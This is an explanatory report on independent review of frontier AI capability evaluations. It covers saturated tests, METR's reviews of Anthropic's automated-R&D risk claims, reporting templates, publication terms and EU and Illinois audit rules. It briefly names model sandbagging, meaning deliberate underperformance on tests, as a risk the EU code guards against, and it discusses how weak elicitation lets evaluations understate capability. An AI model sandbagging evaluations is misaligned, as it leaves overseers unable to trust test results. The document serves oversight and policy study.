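Zero Energy took AISI five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. It can no longer help show that a model as capable as Astra lacks an ability. Testers call a test saturated when models score so close to the top that it can't distinguish between them or rule out an ability. A high score on a saturated test may not show that a model is dangerous, since the real task could be much harder, but the developer has no failure to cite as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Re-running the test won't help, because the reviewer will get the high score again.

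In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examines that survey closely.

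The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been poor evidence that the risk was very low.

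Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk, so any errors toward low risk remained. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that their answers would help it decide whether it could rule out a higher risk level.

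Anthropic reported that none of the five survey participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field.

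This was a sensible way to separate the quality of an argument from the truth of its conclusion. But evidence from months of public use can't support a decision to release a model, because it doesn't exist when the developer decides. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had adequate grounds in February. METR was also uncertain about a broader step in the argument, which was that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research.

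By August, the question had shifted from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. As summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below that threshold, describing it as large "but not yet by a factor of 2".

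METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

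METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but understated how close the company was to the threshold. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, since Anthropic gave METR the more candid version, but it should have told the public about the same doubts.

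METR's broader investigation found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2 are the same result, and they led to different public statements only because the threshold lay between them.

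Outsiders would have struggled to reach METR's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR did not run the unreleased models itself and worked from Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the case. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

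## Reporting the findings, and the rules on outside review

Most reviews of dangerous capability tests, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, involve confidential material. How useful a review is to outsiders therefore depends on what the reviewer writes down and what the developer allows them to publish.

### What the report should contain

| Item | What the reviewer should state |
|---|---|
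| Versions and settings | The checkpoint and how the reviewer confirmed it, which safeguards were on, and the code, scaffold, sampling settings, token budget and grader |
| Access refused | Everything the reviewer asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reasons |
| Time spent | The dates of access, the working days and computing power used, and any days lost to faults |
| Methods tried | Every change to the setup and its effect on the score, including changes that didn't help |
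| Per-task results | Successes and attempts on each task under each setup |
| Uncertainty | The error on each score, and whether it covers the choice of tasks or only repeated runs |
| Developer's response | Its objections in its own words, and any corrections the reviewer made as a result |
| What would change the conclusion | The result, record or new method that would overturn it |

A report is more useful if it covers the methods that failed as well as those that worked. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adjust a setup in steps to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then see whether the score was still rising when the work stopped, and how many prompts the reviewer tried before finding the best one.

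The report should also describe the kind of attacker the reviewer had in mind. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that some evaluations represent a typical user and others a sophisticated or malicious one. A score obtained with a 50-million-token budget and specialist tools may be a fair estimate of what a criminal group could do with the model, but far too high for a novice.

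Publishing per-task results can conflict with the need to keep a test secret. If the test belongs to the developer, the reviewer can give the developer everything and publish the results under task numbers that reveal nothing about the content. If the test is the reviewer's own and private, the reviewer can publish only how many tasks had different results and by how much, and give the full list to a government institute.

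Findings about elicitation also go out of date. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI audits, includes a field for the conditions that would make an evaluation obsolete. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. For example, a reviewer might write that a finding of "below the threshold" holds only until someone releases a scaffold that clearly raises scores on similar tasks.

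Some discrepancies will still have no explanation when the review ends. A report on one could read like this, with invented numbers:

> The developer reported 30% on 60 network-attack tasks, averaged over five runs. The review team ran the same checkpoint ten times with the developer's code and settings and got 38%. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 2 to 14 points on these tasks. The team's copy of the grader gave the developer's saved answers the same marks as before, and correcting two differences in tool versions did not close the gap. The team read 40 of its successful runs and found no cheating. The developer believes that server time-outs lowered its score, but it kept no server records, so the team could not check. The cause is unknown, and the gap is not evidence of carelessness. Both scores are below the 50% threshold. Until someone explains the difference, readers should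 use 38% as the lower bound on what the model can do. A new run on the original servers could show whether time-outs were the cause.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two scores, so calling them "broadly consistent" would be wrong. Writing that the developer "understated" its score would also be wrong, because that suggests a motive nobody has established.

### Short access and narrow scope

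A genuine score above the threshold counts no matter how short the review was, but a reviewer who finds no elicitation gap in four days may not have had time to find one.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer's elicitation was weak. If 20 days of work would expose a weakness half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 25%. If four days of work would expose it one time in five, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 35%. After the shorter review, the reviewer should therefore report something like "we found no gap in four days with two scaffolds", not that the elicitation was adequate.

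A review's scope also limits what its findings can support. METR's review of the fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights, so nobody could fairly cite it as support for the release. The report should say who chose the scope and which decisive results fell outside it. Otherwise, a developer can have only its strongest test reviewed and tell the public that outsiders checked its testing.

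### The terms of publication

Reviewers usually get access to unreleased models and internal records under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that the public can rarely see their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the reviews.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common terms in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies it, along with some further rules of its own. These terms give the reviewer more control than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

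| Question | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio's principles, including AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text? | OpenAI had to approve the published account | SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up; the developer sees the report in advance |
| What could the developer remove? | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information | Confidential business information, but not results it dislikes |
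| What do readers learn about changes? | METR said that OpenAI's approval had changed no conclusions | SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |

METR was candid about the terms it worked under, so readers know how far to trust its report. But OpenAI's veto over the report could do harm even though it was disclosed, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with a finding that threatened a release.

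The term "confidential business information" is a weak point in SecureBio's terms too. It can cover a scaffold, a token budget or a list of abandoned prompts, and a finding of weak elicitation may depend on those details. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI had METR remove a comparison on grounds of confidentiality, and it could probably have done the same under SecureBio's rules. A reviewer can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few facts that the developer can never remove, such as both scores, the threshold, and whether the reviewer considers the elicitation weak.

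In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and report whether any redaction mattered. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body, so a reviewer could still act on a finding that can't be published.

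Payment is another source of pressure. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other reviews. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Refusing such payment removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but a reviewer who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. AEF-1 alone can't prevent this, because a developer that dislikes its terms can hire a reviewer who doesn't follow it.

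Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would make reviewers less dependent on any one company. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so someone else would have to decide who gets the money.

### What the law requires

The most detailed rules on elicitation are in the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers that sign it promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" in their evaluations. They must minimize the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, and test with tools and scaffolds like those the model's users will have.

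The same chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. These evaluators should get enough computing power for repeat runs, engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores, and adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version where appropriate. The chapter gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

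The Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to be reproducible, but it does not require anyone to reproduce the results. It lists successful reproduction by independent parties as one way to show reproducibility. A developer can instead give its data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office (the EU body that oversees these models), or rely on public interfaces and standard tools.

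Signatories must also send the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to catch many faults reliably. If a broken tool spoiled 30% of the runs, five random samples would miss the problem about 17% of the time, and if it spoiled 10%, they would miss it about 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should for every decisive result.

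Re-elicitation could also matter after a release, because another clause requires a signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been materially undermined. Better evaluation methods, or signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, can be such grounds. A reviewer who gets a model over a threshold that its developer said it was below would have a strong case for demanding an update.

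Signing the Code of Practice is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results.

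The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, but it can ban copying and note-taking or make the auditor read the materials on its premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois law does not require the auditor to reproduce test results and sets no standard for elicitation. An auditor might still have good reason to re-run a test. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to test with the best available scaffold, the auditor may need to try another scaffold to check whether it did. The auditor has very little to check if the developer promises only "appropriate" testing.

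Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. Neither law requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so neither requires an outside auditor to repeat a developer's tests.

### What developers have promised

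Some of these laws refer to developers' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. The December 2025 paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI reportedly scored 25% on having third parties replicate its tests. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one competitor had already promised to follow.

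The ratings measure written promises, and a developer may do more or less than it has promised. OpenAI, for instance, has given METR and SecureBio much better access than one would expect from a score of 25%.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued new versions of their frameworks since the rating, but the passages on outside testing that Charnock and colleagues quote are still vague. Anthropic's policy says evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's also includes external evaluations "as appropriate". In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of these passages commits the company to letting anyone reproduce a result.

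The laws may give developers a reason to stay vague. California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that promises to have outsiders reproduce every decisive test takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising only what is "appropriate". Voluntary promises are therefore unlikely to make reproduction routine.

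### Should re-runs be compulsory?

The main argument for outside checks comes from Brundage and colleagues, who argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Publishing more information can't solve the problem when many of the important details have to stay confidential, so someone independent has to see those details and report on them. As a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, they recommend the second of their four levels of assurance, at which auditors reproduce a sample of the developer's internal tests. To speed up adoption, they suggest that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and clarify how insurance covers AI risks.

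A legal requirement would go further, and there is a good argument for one. The developer now decides whether anyone may repeat a test, and it has the least reason to agree when it suspects that the score is too low.

Cost is the weakest objection. Brundage and colleagues' very rough estimate for an audit at the second level starts at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers. Cost is a bigger problem for reviewers than for developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that reviewers are often short of resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good enough. A law would have to make developers pay for the computing power.

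The shortage of qualified reviewers is a more serious problem. Few people have both the elicitation skills and the subject knowledge, and reviewers also need security good enough to handle dangerous material. If a law suddenly required hundreds of re-runs, developers would hire whoever was available, and a low score from a poor reviewer would give false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, but both would take time to set up.

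The 20 working days (four weeks) can also delay a release, because developers often finish a model shortly before they release it. Reviewers can save some time by setting up the tests on an earlier checkpoint and repeating only the decisive ones on the final model. A developer that doesn't want to wait could release the model with the stronger safeguards and relax them if the review confirms the low score.

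A narrow rule would answer most of these objections. It would require a re-run only when a developer relies on a low score to avoid stronger safeguards, and only for the results that decision depends on. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to let a reviewer repeat the four biology tests that kept GPT-6 Astra below the Critical level, starting with the AAV test. The cyber tests would not have needed a re-run, because OpenAI had already strengthened its cyber safeguards.
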